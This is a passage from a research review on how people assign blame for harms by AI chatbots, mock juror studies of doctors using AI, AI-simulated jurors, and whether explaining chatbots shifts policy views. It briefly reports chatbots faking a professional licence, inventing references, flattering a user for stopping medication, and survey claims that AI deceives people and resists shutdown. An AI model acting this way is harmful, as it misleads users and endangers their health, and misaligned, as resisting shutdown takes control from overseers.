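In another experiment, with 101 people, describing an AI as more like a person did reduce the company's share of responsibility. In the scenario, the AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. One version called it "Tony" and said it played the guitar, had "situational awareness" and could "make intentional decisions", which is very close to the agent theory. In that version, the AI's share of responsibility rose from 5.8% to 10.2%, and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%.

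The results may differ mainly because the experiments asked about blame in different ways. In the Tony experiment, participants had to divide 100% of the blame among five parties, so blaming the machine more meant blaming somebody else less. The vaccine experiment asked about each party separately, so people could blame everyone more. Joo warns that the findings are sensitive to how the question is asked. The Tony results are also fragile because the p-values of 0.04 and 0.045 come from one-sided tests, and neither result would be statistically significant with the more usual two-sided tests.

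Joo collected the answers in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and none of the AIs in these two experiments was a chatbot. People now have far more experience with programs that talk like Tony. But even with Tony's description, participants gave him an average rating of only 2.98 out of 7 for having a mind, compared with 2.14 for the version without a personality.

*The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*, by Mello and colleagues, appears to offer stronger evidence that blame moves from creators to machines. In its first study, which measured trust but not blame, 309 people talked to a chatbot that used either more or less humanlike language, and they trusted the more humanlike one more. In the second, 430 people read six descriptions of good and bad things done by an AI home assistant, which was very humanlike, slightly humanlike or not at all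 humanlike. People blamed the assistant itself more when it was made humanlike.

The claim that this blame came from the company depends on a correlation. Participants who held the AI more responsible held the company less responsible (r = −0.68). The correlation is strong, but it reflects differences between participants. Some people may generally blame machines and others companies, which would produce the correlation even if a humanlike description left the company's rating unchanged. Joo found a weaker correlation (−0.44) in a study of 180 people who had to divide 100% of the responsibility. Part of that correlation arises because a larger share for one party leaves less for the others. The experiments therefore support the claim that humanlike descriptions increase blame for the machine much better than the claim that they reduce blame for the company.

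### Blaming a mere tool

People can blame a machine without holding the agent theory. In a driving study described by PsyPost (2023), 746 people in one experiment and 194 in another judged stories about a driver and an AI assistant that gave advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants called the assistant a tool but still held it partly responsible for the outcome, according to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*. They did not hold a navigation instrument without AI responsible. Features unrelated to a failure can also lead people to blame a robot. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites an experiment in which a robot that behaved autonomously got more of the blame or credit for a result, even though its autonomy had not directly contributed to it.

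Whether a machine gets more blame than a person in its place seems to depend on the setting. *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) cites studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and others in which they blamed humans more for air crashes. Earlier results also conflict on whether people hold the AI or its developer more responsible. Researchers have suggested that people judge humans largely by their intentions and machines by the outcome, especially after physical harm.

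In Qiao and colleagues' own experiment, 298 participants read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after using a mental health service. The service was either a human therapist on a helpline or an AI therapist called BeBetter. Participants judged the therapist, the clinician who had recommended the service, and either the human therapist's trainer or the AI company's founder.

People blamed the AI therapist about as much as the human one. Participants blamed an uncaring human therapist more than his trainer or the clinician, but when the AI was uncaring, their blame did not differ reliably between the program, the founder and the clinician. Putting a machine in the therapist's place therefore led people to connect its maker more closely with the harm, the opposite of what a company would want if it hoped to shift blame onto its AI.

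Participants' explanations suggest why. One wrote that BeBetter "is a computer program!" and could not be culpable at all. Another thought the founder should have trained the software better "before playing with people’s lives". Participants also thought the AI therapist was less able than the human one to foresee the self-harm when the replies were unhelpful, but they did not blame it less.

In one version of the story, the therapist, whether human or AI, followed a script, which was meant to make the replies less responsive to the patient. This doesn't test the script theory, because both kinds of therapist followed a script and nobody varied who had written the AI's words.

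The interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs* better reflect how people judge chatbots in use. All 34 participants compared manipulative and neutral replies in 11 scenarios and said who was responsible. When a chatbot claimed to have a professional licence number, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it supplied references that it seemed to have invented, 11 blamed the company, 13 the model and 2 the user. Six blamed the user for being taken in by excessive flattery.

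The same people judged every scenario, yet the totals varied more than they should have if each person had one theory of chatbots and that theory determined whom they blamed. Perhaps people saw a fake licence as somebody's decision and a false reference as a malfunction. They may also have several theories and use whichever suits the case. Either way, asking someone once how chatbots work would be a poor way to predict whom they will blame for a particular reply.

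In one scenario, similar to the case of the 15-year-old, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. Some participants found the reply comforting. One of them called it "heart-warming" but felt deceived after seeing a more responsible answer. Another participant held nobody responsible, and one thought a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area". Companies have used disclaimers in much the same way in court.

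### Mock jurors and doctors who use AI

Research with mock jurors has concentrated on doctors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Participants read that an AI system had recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

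Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the study with Americans in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Higher ratings mean the doctor seemed more reasonable, and so less likely to be liable.

| AI's advice and the doctor's decision | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
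| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In both years, the doctor who rejected standard advice from the AI was judged most harshly, partly because this doctor gave an unusual dose. But the doctor who gave the same unusual dose on the AI's advice was judged much less harshly, so agreeing with the AI offered some protection.

That protection seems to have weakened. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. By then, many Americans had used or read about ChatGPT and its mistakes, which may have made them less impressed by a computer's advice. But the two studies also recruited people through different companies and worded the main question slightly differently, which may explain part of the drop.

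Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint rather than on juries. They rated a colleague who accepted standard advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. Medical training evidently didn't remove the pattern, though it is not training in how AI works.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people decided whether a radiologist was liable for missing an abnormality on a scan. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when an AI had found it.

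When the AI had also missed the bleeding, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did so among those who learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that the error rates corrected this. Another possible explanation is that jurors would infer from a low false omission rate that the AI's all-clears are usually right, and that the radiologist therefore had a good reason to rely on one. The figure may have made the AI look more trustworthy to some jurors and less so to others.

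This is the best evidence from mock juries that information about an AI can change a decision on liability. But the information was about how often the AI is wrong, not how it works. A juror could accept the error rate and believe that the program follows rules, looks up similar scans or understands what it sees.

How careful the doctor appeared also had a large effect. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 people, published in March 2026. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged the bleeding and the radiologist wrongly disagreed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist had also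 looked before seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient.

These studies leave out the company that made the AI. American malpractice law generally holds the physician liable for negligence, and the seller's liability is limited (AJMC, *FAQs About AI in Radiology*, 2026). When a chatbot advises a teenager at home, there is no doctor to blame. If jurors think a careful doctor would usually follow an AI's advice, they might also excuse the teenager for following it and blame the company instead. But a hospital's approved system may deserve more trust than a general chatbot, and nobody in these experiments had to judge a patient who chose to rely on a chatbot.

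### The missing mock trial

No known published mock trial has varied what jurors believe about how a chatbot works. The closest experiments changed a few words in a story or gave a machine a personality, and they collected ratings instead of verdicts. Participants in the malpractice studies judged individually whether a doctor was reasonable or had met a duty of care. These studies didn't report damages.

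A suitable experiment would give every group the same chat transcript, the same warnings and the same evidence about what the company knew, and vary only an expert's account of the program. One expert might say that it continues text with likely words, and another that it pursues goals. Researchers could then compare verdicts, damages and the reasons jurors gave each other. A version with a scripted chatbot would be harder to design, because if employees had written the dangerous sentence, the company would also have known about it.

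DOAR, a jury consultancy, surveyed 1,010 Americans eligible for jury service about suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Two-thirds said that companies should bear responsibility when their systems play a role in a suicide. That is encouraging for families, but the question assumes that the chatbot played a role, which companies dispute in court. The survey also doesn't show whether the other third held the chatbot, the user or nobody responsible.

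### Language models as jurors

Some companies sell simulated jurors, language models that answer as if they were people of a given age, income or political party. Researchers could use them to test hundreds of descriptions of a chatbot in an afternoon, but the results would be hard to trust without comparing them with those from a human jury.

Harrington and Stillwell (2026) made such a comparison in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*. They first let models invent their own jurors. One model produced a 102-year-old who worked part-time as a marine biologist and part-time as a DJ, and another produced Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. Harrington and Stillwell then recruited hundreds of real people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were on a scale from 0 to 10, and gave three models those people's demographic details.

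The real participants' ratings differed from their group's average by 2.03 points. GPT-4.1 was off by 2.52 points, Gemini 2.5 by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.36. A program that ignored demographics and always gave the human average would therefore have been more accurate than all three. Claude rated the evidence 2.34 points too low on average, and Gemini rated it 0.81 too high. Some models also did worse when they imitated people with low incomes or less education. Researchers who used only one of these models might have mistaken its bias for public opinion.

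These were models from 2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable. Harrington and Stillwell also got better results by training an open model on their human answers. But a model that is better at law or mathematics is not necessarily better at reproducing the mistakes and disagreements of ordinary jurors. The law firm Holland & Hart points out that for most cases, nothing online describes how jurors will react, so a model's predictions can only be based on commentary about other cases. Trials over chatbots have produced hardly any verdicts to base predictions on. The companies that train the leading models would also be defendants in many of these trials, and how they train the models affects how the models describe AI.

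Simulated jurors who agree with each other may still disagree with people. In October 2025 the University of North Carolina held a mock trial based on a real robbery case against a Black teenager, with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), the three chatbots discussed the case and unanimously acquitted him, but the judge in the real case had found him guilty. One trial without a human jury can't show which verdict was better, or what 12 people would have decided.

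### From a blame rating to a verdict

A participant who rates Dr. A.I.'s responsibility at 50 out of 100 can define responsibility however they like, but a juror has to answer narrower questions using the judge's definitions. These include whether a product was defective and whether the defect helped cause the harm. A juror could therefore put half the moral blame on the chatbot and still answer yes to every question about the company.

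The short stories also present as settled some facts that lawyers would dispute at trial. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the patient's decline. In a real case, jurors might spend days hearing about a user's earlier illness, the company's safety tests and what its staff wrote to each other. After that, a few words such as "it tried" may influence jurors less, although lawyers can repeat those words throughout a trial, which could increase their influence.

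Expert witnesses might correct jurors' folk theories or replace them with new ones. Tobia and colleagues note that real jurors would usually hear from an expert on each side, and that nobody knows whether the two experts' influence would cancel out. In a chatbot case, the experts might agree on how the model works and disagree only about whether the company could have prevented the dangerous answer.

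Jurors also have to reach a decision together. If a court drew 12 people at random from a population in which two-thirds would hold the company responsible, as in DOAR's survey, the chance that all 12 held that view would be (2/3)¹², or less than 1%. Nearly every jury would therefore start out divided. A juror who understood chatbots, or who confidently misunderstood them, could influence the rest, but none of these experiments measured that influence.

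Finally, nobody can sue the chatbot. In many American states, jurors can divide fault by percentage among people and companies, much as Joo's participants did, but a verdict form would have no line for Tony. How jurors handle Tony's share depends partly on the legal claim. In a negligence case, a juror who thinks the machine acted on its own may conclude that the company wasn't careless. In a product liability case, the same belief could help the family, because a machine that decides by itself to show violent videos to a three-year-old sounds defective.

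Joo's figures show how much this could matter. Participants divided responsibility among the AI, the government, the company, its AI management team and the programmer. The last three together received 83% when the AI had no personality and 79% when it was Tony. Removing the AI's share and scaling the rest up to 100% gives them 88% in both versions. An employer is usually liable for what its employees do at work, so if the programmer worked for the company, the details about Tony's guitar and intentional decisions would have barely reduced the company's liability.

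## Whether explaining chatbots changes policy preferences: tests from 2022 to 2026

Voters get only brief explanations of how chatbots work, such as a short video, a few lines in a newspaper or a sentence at the top of a poll. If folk theories determine which rules people want, even a brief explanation should affect what they tell pollsters about regulation, as long as they understand and believe it.

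Researchers have to test whether explaining chatbots changes what people believe about them, and then whether it changes which rules people want. They have good evidence on beliefs but very little on policy preferences. Most studies either measure only beliefs or compare people who already know a lot about AI with people who don't, and such a comparison can't isolate the effect of the knowledge.

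### Three videos about language models

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people videos of less than five minutes. All the videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and the same short account of how language models learn from data. The remaining part presented the models in one of three ways:

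- as machines, by explaining the processes that produce their text
- as tools, by describing the tasks they are good for
- as companions, by describing them as possible social partners with agency and intentions

The machine video is close to the predictor theory, and the companion video is close to the agent theory.

In November 2024, 470 American adults without a background in computing watched either one of the videos or no video. They then rated the degree to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

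| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that included intentions and free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video therefore moved people about half a point towards the agent theory on the two kinds of capacity that matter to that theory. The overall difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn some conclusions of their own.

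Viewers of the machine video credited language models with about as much of a mind as people who had watched nothing, although Weizenbaum had expected a plain explanation to dispel a program's "magic". The ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, because outside the companion group their average was already close to the lowest possible. The cognitive ratings had more room, but someone who has just learned how a model generates text can still reasonably think that it reasons or remembers things.

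Viewers of the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 compared with 4.48) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70). If people who like a technology want fewer rules for it, an accurate explanation could reduce support for regulation. Chen and colleagues did not ask about policy, so they could not test this.

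In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 604 new people and found that the companion video had the same effect. Participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta, some of whose answers contradicted themselves. They gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. The companion video made people see more of a mind in language models but didn't make them any more likely to follow a model's advice, and policy preferences might be just as hard to change.

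The machine video did seem to make its viewers better at noticing errors. They agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with an average of 62% for all participants. They also agreed with slightly more of the consistent answers than other people did, which suggests they hadn't just become more suspicious. Noticing contradictions might have helped Steven Schwartz, whose invented "Varghese" opinion was about two different men.

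The companion video's effect may not last. Some viewers spent a few minutes answering the factual questions with a flawed chatbot before they rated the models' capacities. Their cognitive ratings were about 0.4 points lower than those of viewers who did the rating first, enough to undo much of the video's effect.

### People who know more about AI

Several polls compare people who know more about AI with people who know less. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the pollsters mean different things by knowledge.

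Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) concludes that the more people know about what AI can do, the more likely they are to support stronger regulation. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, published the results. Respondents took a 16-question quiz on whether AI can already do various things, such as translate correctly or feel genuine emotions. About a quarter got at least 12 answers right, and 15% got seven or fewer. Of the high scorers, 79% thought the possibility of human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the low scorers.

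The quiz may have produced part of this gap. Bryson Gillette marked respondents correct for saying that AI can already deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown. People who already fear AI are more likely to give these answers, which raises their scores. People who hold the agent theory would also do well on these questions, even if they knew nothing about how language models work.

Low scorers were also less impressed by the benefits. Only 68% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. Some low scorers may have had no strong opinions or been clicking through the survey, in which case knowing less did not cause their lower concern about extinction.

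The pattern was different when people rated their own knowledge. Among those who called it advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, compared with 39% of low scorers on the quiz. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported it. Respondents could support more than one approach, and evidently many did, since heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among AI workers. Daily users of AI most often supported regulation like that for software, although 39% supported unrestricted development.

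Knowledge may have more to do with which rules people prefer. Among low scorers and people who had never used AI tools, an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe was one of the three most popular approaches. Among high scorers, the most popular approach was regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, and a pause wasn't in the top three. These rankings are within each group, so a larger share of high scorers than of low scorers might still have supported a pause.

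Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested a different kind of knowledge in a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents had to recognise face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence. The 3,274 who got all three right were 0.26 points more supportive of regulation on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for country, age, education, income and several attitudes. The gap between people with high and low education was larger, at 0.66 points. None of the three questions concerned how an AI system works, so respondents could answer them all correctly and still believe that a person writes a chatbot's replies.

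### What mattered in Germany

In June 2023 the polling company Forsa telephoned 1,506 people for the German government, and 90% of them thought there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used the answers to build a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with arrows from some answers to others, in which the probability of each answer depends directly only on the answers whose arrows lead to it. They then estimated how much each factor mattered, using the formula

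S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the answer to explain and X is the factor. S is large if people with different values of X give very different answers on average.

| Factor | Whether AI needs legal requirements | Whether the EU's planned rules are strict enough |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the EU's planned rules | 32.9% | – |
| Voting intention | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| Having recently seen or heard about AI in the media | 12.3% | 0.0% |
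| Feeling well informed about AI | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Fear that AI will become uncontrollable | 0.4% | 87.7% |
| Education | 0.3% | 0.1% |

How informed people felt was almost unrelated to whether they wanted legal requirements. Feeling informed is a poor measure of understanding, but a relationship this weak makes it unlikely that people want rules because they feel ignorant.

The larger published percentages are easy to misread because they appear to describe variation in the model's predictions, which is much smaller than variation in people's actual answers. Cremaschi and colleagues report that support for legal requirements was about 93% among people who found the EU's rules too weak, 92% among those who found them appropriate, 88% among those who didn't know and 73% among those who found them too strict. Applying the formula to these shares and the group sizes gives about 4.5%, not the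 published 32.9%. Much of the remaining link is also close to circular, because people who find planned rules too strict are naturally less keen on rules.

The survey's closest measure of the agent theory was the fear that AI will become uncontrollable. Of those who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48% thought the EU's rules too weak, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. The fear was barely related to whether people wanted any rules at all. A belief about AI could therefore influence how strict people want the rules to be, even when nearly everyone agrees that rules are necessary. But the software drew its arrows from correlations, within limits that the researchers set, so they don't show whether fear led people to see the rules as weak or the reverse.

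### Experts and enthusiasts

People who build or study AI systems presumably understand how chatbots work far better than the public does. In 2025, Pew Research Center compared the views of about 1,000 American AI experts with those of the general public. It found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Yet similar shares of the two groups, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public, were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

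The experts did not want much less regulation, as they should have if misunderstanding were the main reason for wanting it. Their knowledge may reduce one worry and add another, or their jobs may influence their views more than their knowledge does. Either way, teaching everyone what the experts know might not make the demand for regulation disappear.

Research in the *Journal of Marketing*, led by Chiara Longoni of Bocconi University, found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. Longoni's explanation is that they see AI as "magical" and feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, summarised the research in *The AI Knowledge Paradox* (2025) and used it to argue for disclosure rules, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory safety plans.

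The finding is about using AI, not regulating it. It also fits poorly with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which explaining how language models work made people feel more positive about them. A five-minute video may make a technology less intimidating without teaching people its limits. Or people who know a lot about AI may be more sceptical for some other reason, such as a habit of checking claims, which could also be why they learned about it.

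### The FrameWorks experiments

The closest thing to a direct test comes from *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems. It describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in total. In each, some participants read a short message about AI and others read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about AI and about policy.

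Two of the messages in the first experiment contained only a definition. One defined AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". The other added that AI doesn't have awareness or consciousness like humans do, which contradicts a common version of the agent theory. Participants then rated eight proposals, including limits on the data companies may collect, federal approval of training data and a US Department of Artificial Intelligence.

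This experiment could have shown whether an explanation changes policy preferences, because the researchers gave randomly chosen groups a plain description of the mechanism and asked everyone which policies they supported. But neither the methods supplement nor the brief for campaigners that it accompanies includes results for the policy questions. The supplement's results appendix covers only misconceptions about AI and beliefs about bias.

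The published effects on beliefs are modest. Messages about the people who design, test and use AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% in one version and 6.2% in another. Comparing AI to an amplifier of society's biases reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4%. According to the brief, a definition alone was apparently not enough to make people understand that AI can be biased.

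FrameWorks may have left out the policy results because they were null or went in an unwelcome direction, or because the brief was about understanding. Campaigners would have liked to hear that a single sentence increased support for regulation, so the omission is very weak evidence that it didn't.

If FrameWorks Institute divided participants evenly, each group in its three experiments had a little over 220 people, so a comparison between two groups will often miss an effect smaller than about 0.27 standard deviations. The experiments also compared 32 messages with a control group. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two messages would seem to affect any given outcome even if none had an effect, so it matters whether an organisation publishes all its results or only those that support its recommendations.

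All the messages except the two plain definitions also argued for a cause. One message in the second experiment said that the government was failing in its responsibility and must regulate AI. Even the explanation of how people are involved at every stage ended by calling for policies to prevent harm. Anyone who supports regulation after reading such a message may have been persuaded by the argument rather than the explanation.

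The experiments were also mostly about AI in general, not chatbots. FrameWorks dates them to between July 2022 and March 2023, so the first probably came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the supplement says focus groups held in August 2023 helped the researchers choose messages for these surveys, so at least one of the dates must be wrong.

The focus groups suggest how explanation could affect policy preferences. FrameWorks Institute reports that some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. They seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness, and began to talk about AI as something people can control. A person who no longer fears a takeover might lose interest in a ban and become more interested in rules for companies. But people in a focus group influence each other, and they may also tell researchers what they think the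 researchers want to hear. The reassurance is also not entirely logical, because a program can cause serious harm without being conscious.

### Using AI and reading about its effects

People can also learn about chatbots by using them. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment that gave 1,041 working-age people in Britain three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

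Participants in the ChatGPT group were afterwards less likely to support government limits on AI and less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. The researchers had predicted that this group would become more negative about AI. Because assignment was random, the result is good evidence that something about using ChatGPT reduced support for limits, at least immediately afterwards.

But using ChatGPT for half an hour teaches people what it can do for them without explaining how it works. A participant could have finished all three tasks still believing that ChatGPT looks up its answers. Unlike most people in Britain in July 2023, everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, so the participants may have been more inclined than most to like it.

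The same people became more supportive of progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to gain from AI but wanted the government to help others who might lose. So people can want less government control of a technology and more government help with its consequences. A poll that asks only whether the government should "do more about AI" would combine these two preferences.

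Experience doesn't always have such an effect. In February 2023 researchers recruited more than 1,500 American online workers and randomly assigned either an algorithm or a human manager to choose their tasks. Having an algorithm choose made no clear difference to whether workers supported using AI in public policy, even when it gave them the worse-paid task. But some of the workers had to sort experts' comments about AI, which again were about its effects on people rather than how it works. Those who read about AI's benefits became more supportive and those who read about its harms became less so, even if the comments contradicted their earlier views. The change was still there days later.

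Information about a technology's effects doesn't reliably change policy views either. Haslberger and colleagues review earlier experiments on automation. In one series by Zhang, information about the risk of losing jobs to machines changed people's beliefs about automation but not which policies they supported. In another, by Gallego and colleagues, information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.

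### Asking people to explain it themselves

Researchers can also ask people for an explanation instead of giving them one. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and toilets, then write down step by step how they worked. Most people found this harder than they had expected and lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called the earlier overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

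Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied the method to politics in 2013. They asked Americans to explain how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Afterward, participants reported understanding the policies less well and took less extreme positions on them. This result suggested that asking for explanations could be an easy way to moderate political disputes.

In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments with more than 1,000 people. Participants again became less sure that they understood a policy after explaining it, but explaining it did not make their positions more moderate.

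These political experiments were about policies, not technologies, but researchers could easily use the method with chatbots. For example, someone who wants to ban companion chatbots for teenagers could try to write down how one produces a reply. If they couldn't, they might become less certain about the ban or decide that nobody should sell teenagers something so hard to understand.

Receiving an explanation may instead increase confidence. People who watched any of the videos by Chen and colleagues were more confident in their judgements about language models' minds than people who watched none (4.95 compared with 4.47), even though the machine and tool videos did not noticeably change those judgements. Some viewers may have become more confident in a theory they already held.

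### When nearly everyone already wants rules

In Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey, people used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the United States at 5.40. Support for regulation was also so widespread in the earlier Searchlight survey that many people who misunderstood chatbots must have shared it.

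High existing support for regulation makes increases hard to detect. Suppose 90% of people already want legal requirements, as in Germany, and an explanation raises this to 92%. Researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. This problem, known as a ceiling effect, applies only to increases. Support would have plenty of room to fall if an explanation reassured many people and they stopped wanting rules.

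Lundgren and Tallberg avoided the ceiling with a conjoint experiment. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and had to reject one proposal in each pair, so they couldn't approve of everything. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

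Aiming to protect people made a proposal 12.5 percentage points more likely to win. Government rules had a 2.9-point advantage over rules written by companies, and international rules had about the same advantage over national ones. Some countries differed from these averages. People in Brazil slightly preferred rules written by companies, and people in China preferred national rules.

People who had passed the three-question quiz had a stronger preference than others for the government making the rules, but they gave safety about the same weight. This comparison was exploratory, and the better-informed people may have had other reasons to distrust companies.

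The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI's consequences for society were unpredictable. People might think this because they know that a language model selects its next word partly at random, or because they imagine a machine with secret plans, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these groups.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to have given people competing accounts of how a chatbot works and then had them choose between rules. Researchers could run one without deceiving anyone, because each of the four folk theories is partly true of a chatbot in 2026. They could give each random group a true but incomplete account of the same product:

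- The company's staff write standing instructions about what it may say.
- It searches the web and uses the pages it finds.
- It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word.
- It can work on a task in many steps and try another way if one fails.

A fifth group would read a text of the same length about the app's price and appearance. Everyone would then read the same story about the 15-year-old who stopped taking her medicine on a chatbot's advice. The texts should not call for action, and a separate group of readers should check beforehand that no text makes the company seem more careless than the others do. In the "Dr. A.I." experiment on wording, only one version mentioned the company's data, which made the result harder to interpret.

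Next, the researchers would have to check whether the texts had changed anyone's beliefs. Asking people to repeat what they had read would mostly test their memory, so it would be better to ask what the chatbot would do in new situations and whether the company could have prevented the advice.

Participants would then choose between two rules at a time, each with a drawback. One rule might let families sue but make the app more expensive, and another might keep teenagers out but require every adult to show an identity document. Asking whether chatbots need "more regulation" would produce a ceiling effect again. The researchers should also repeat the questions with some participants a month later, since a preference that disappears within a week is unlikely to influence an election.

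If half of a group would normally choose the right to sue rather than an age limit, the experiment would need about 1,560 people per group, or 7,800 across all five, to detect a change of five percentage points. That is nearly as many as FrameWorks recruited. But in the seven-country survey, 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. If as many people skipped the explanation, the average effect would shrink and the experiment would need about 21,000 people. Having each person make several choices would reduce the number needed.

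The results would mean different things depending on whether beliefs and choices changed together.

| Beliefs about the chatbot | Choice of rules | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Beliefs about the mechanism may influence preferences |
| Changed | Did not change | People mainly choose rules for other reasons |
| Did not change | Changed | Something else in the texts, such as tone, affected people |
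| Did not change | Did not change | The explanation failed, so the link remains untested |

Even if both changed, the texts might have worked by drawing attention to something people already knew. A reminder that staff write a chatbot's instructions could make readers angrier at the company without teaching them anything. To check this, the researchers could ask participants how they think chatbots work a few weeks before the experiment. A text that works by changing beliefs should have little effect on people who already held the theory it describes. If it affects them as much as everyone else, it is probably working as a reminder.

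## Chatbots that act on their own and calls for bans, 2025 to December 2026

In 2025 and 2026, companies increasingly sold AI agents as well as chatbots that only answer questions. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI developers, quotes OpenAI's guide for developers as describing agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The agent theory was wrong about ELIZA, but it correctly describes part of what many chatbots now do. An AI agent with access to the 15-year-old's pharmacy account could cancel her next prescription as well as advise her to stop taking the medicine.

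### Acting, intending, feeling and legal standing

People can easily infer too much from the word "agent". A program can carry out a task in many steps without having feelings, legal standing or intentions like a person's. More familiar things can also have some of these properties without the others.

| | Carries out tasks in many steps | Has intentions | Has feelings | Is a person in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
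| Dog | Yes | Simple ones | Yes | No |
| Newborn baby | No | Hardly any | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Yes, through its staff | The law attributes its staff's intentions to it | No | Yes |
| AI agent | Yes | Depends on the definition | Disputed | No |

Many AI agents have intentions in the sense that they keep to a goal and try another approach when one fails. Philosophers disagree about whether any machine has intentions in the stronger sense, which also requires knowing and weighing one's own reasons.

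Lawyers use "agent" in another sense, for someone who acts on behalf of a principal, such as an employee who signs a contract for a company. What the agent does on the job usually binds the principal. OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" suggests that the user is the principal. If the 15-year-old had told the program to sort out her prescriptions, the company could argue that the program was acting for her. MacCarthy's liability proposal instead treats the chatbot as the company's agent.

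### Tool or agent

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" because it is the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. He warned that it could take power away from people. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) called this view wrong but increasingly dominant.

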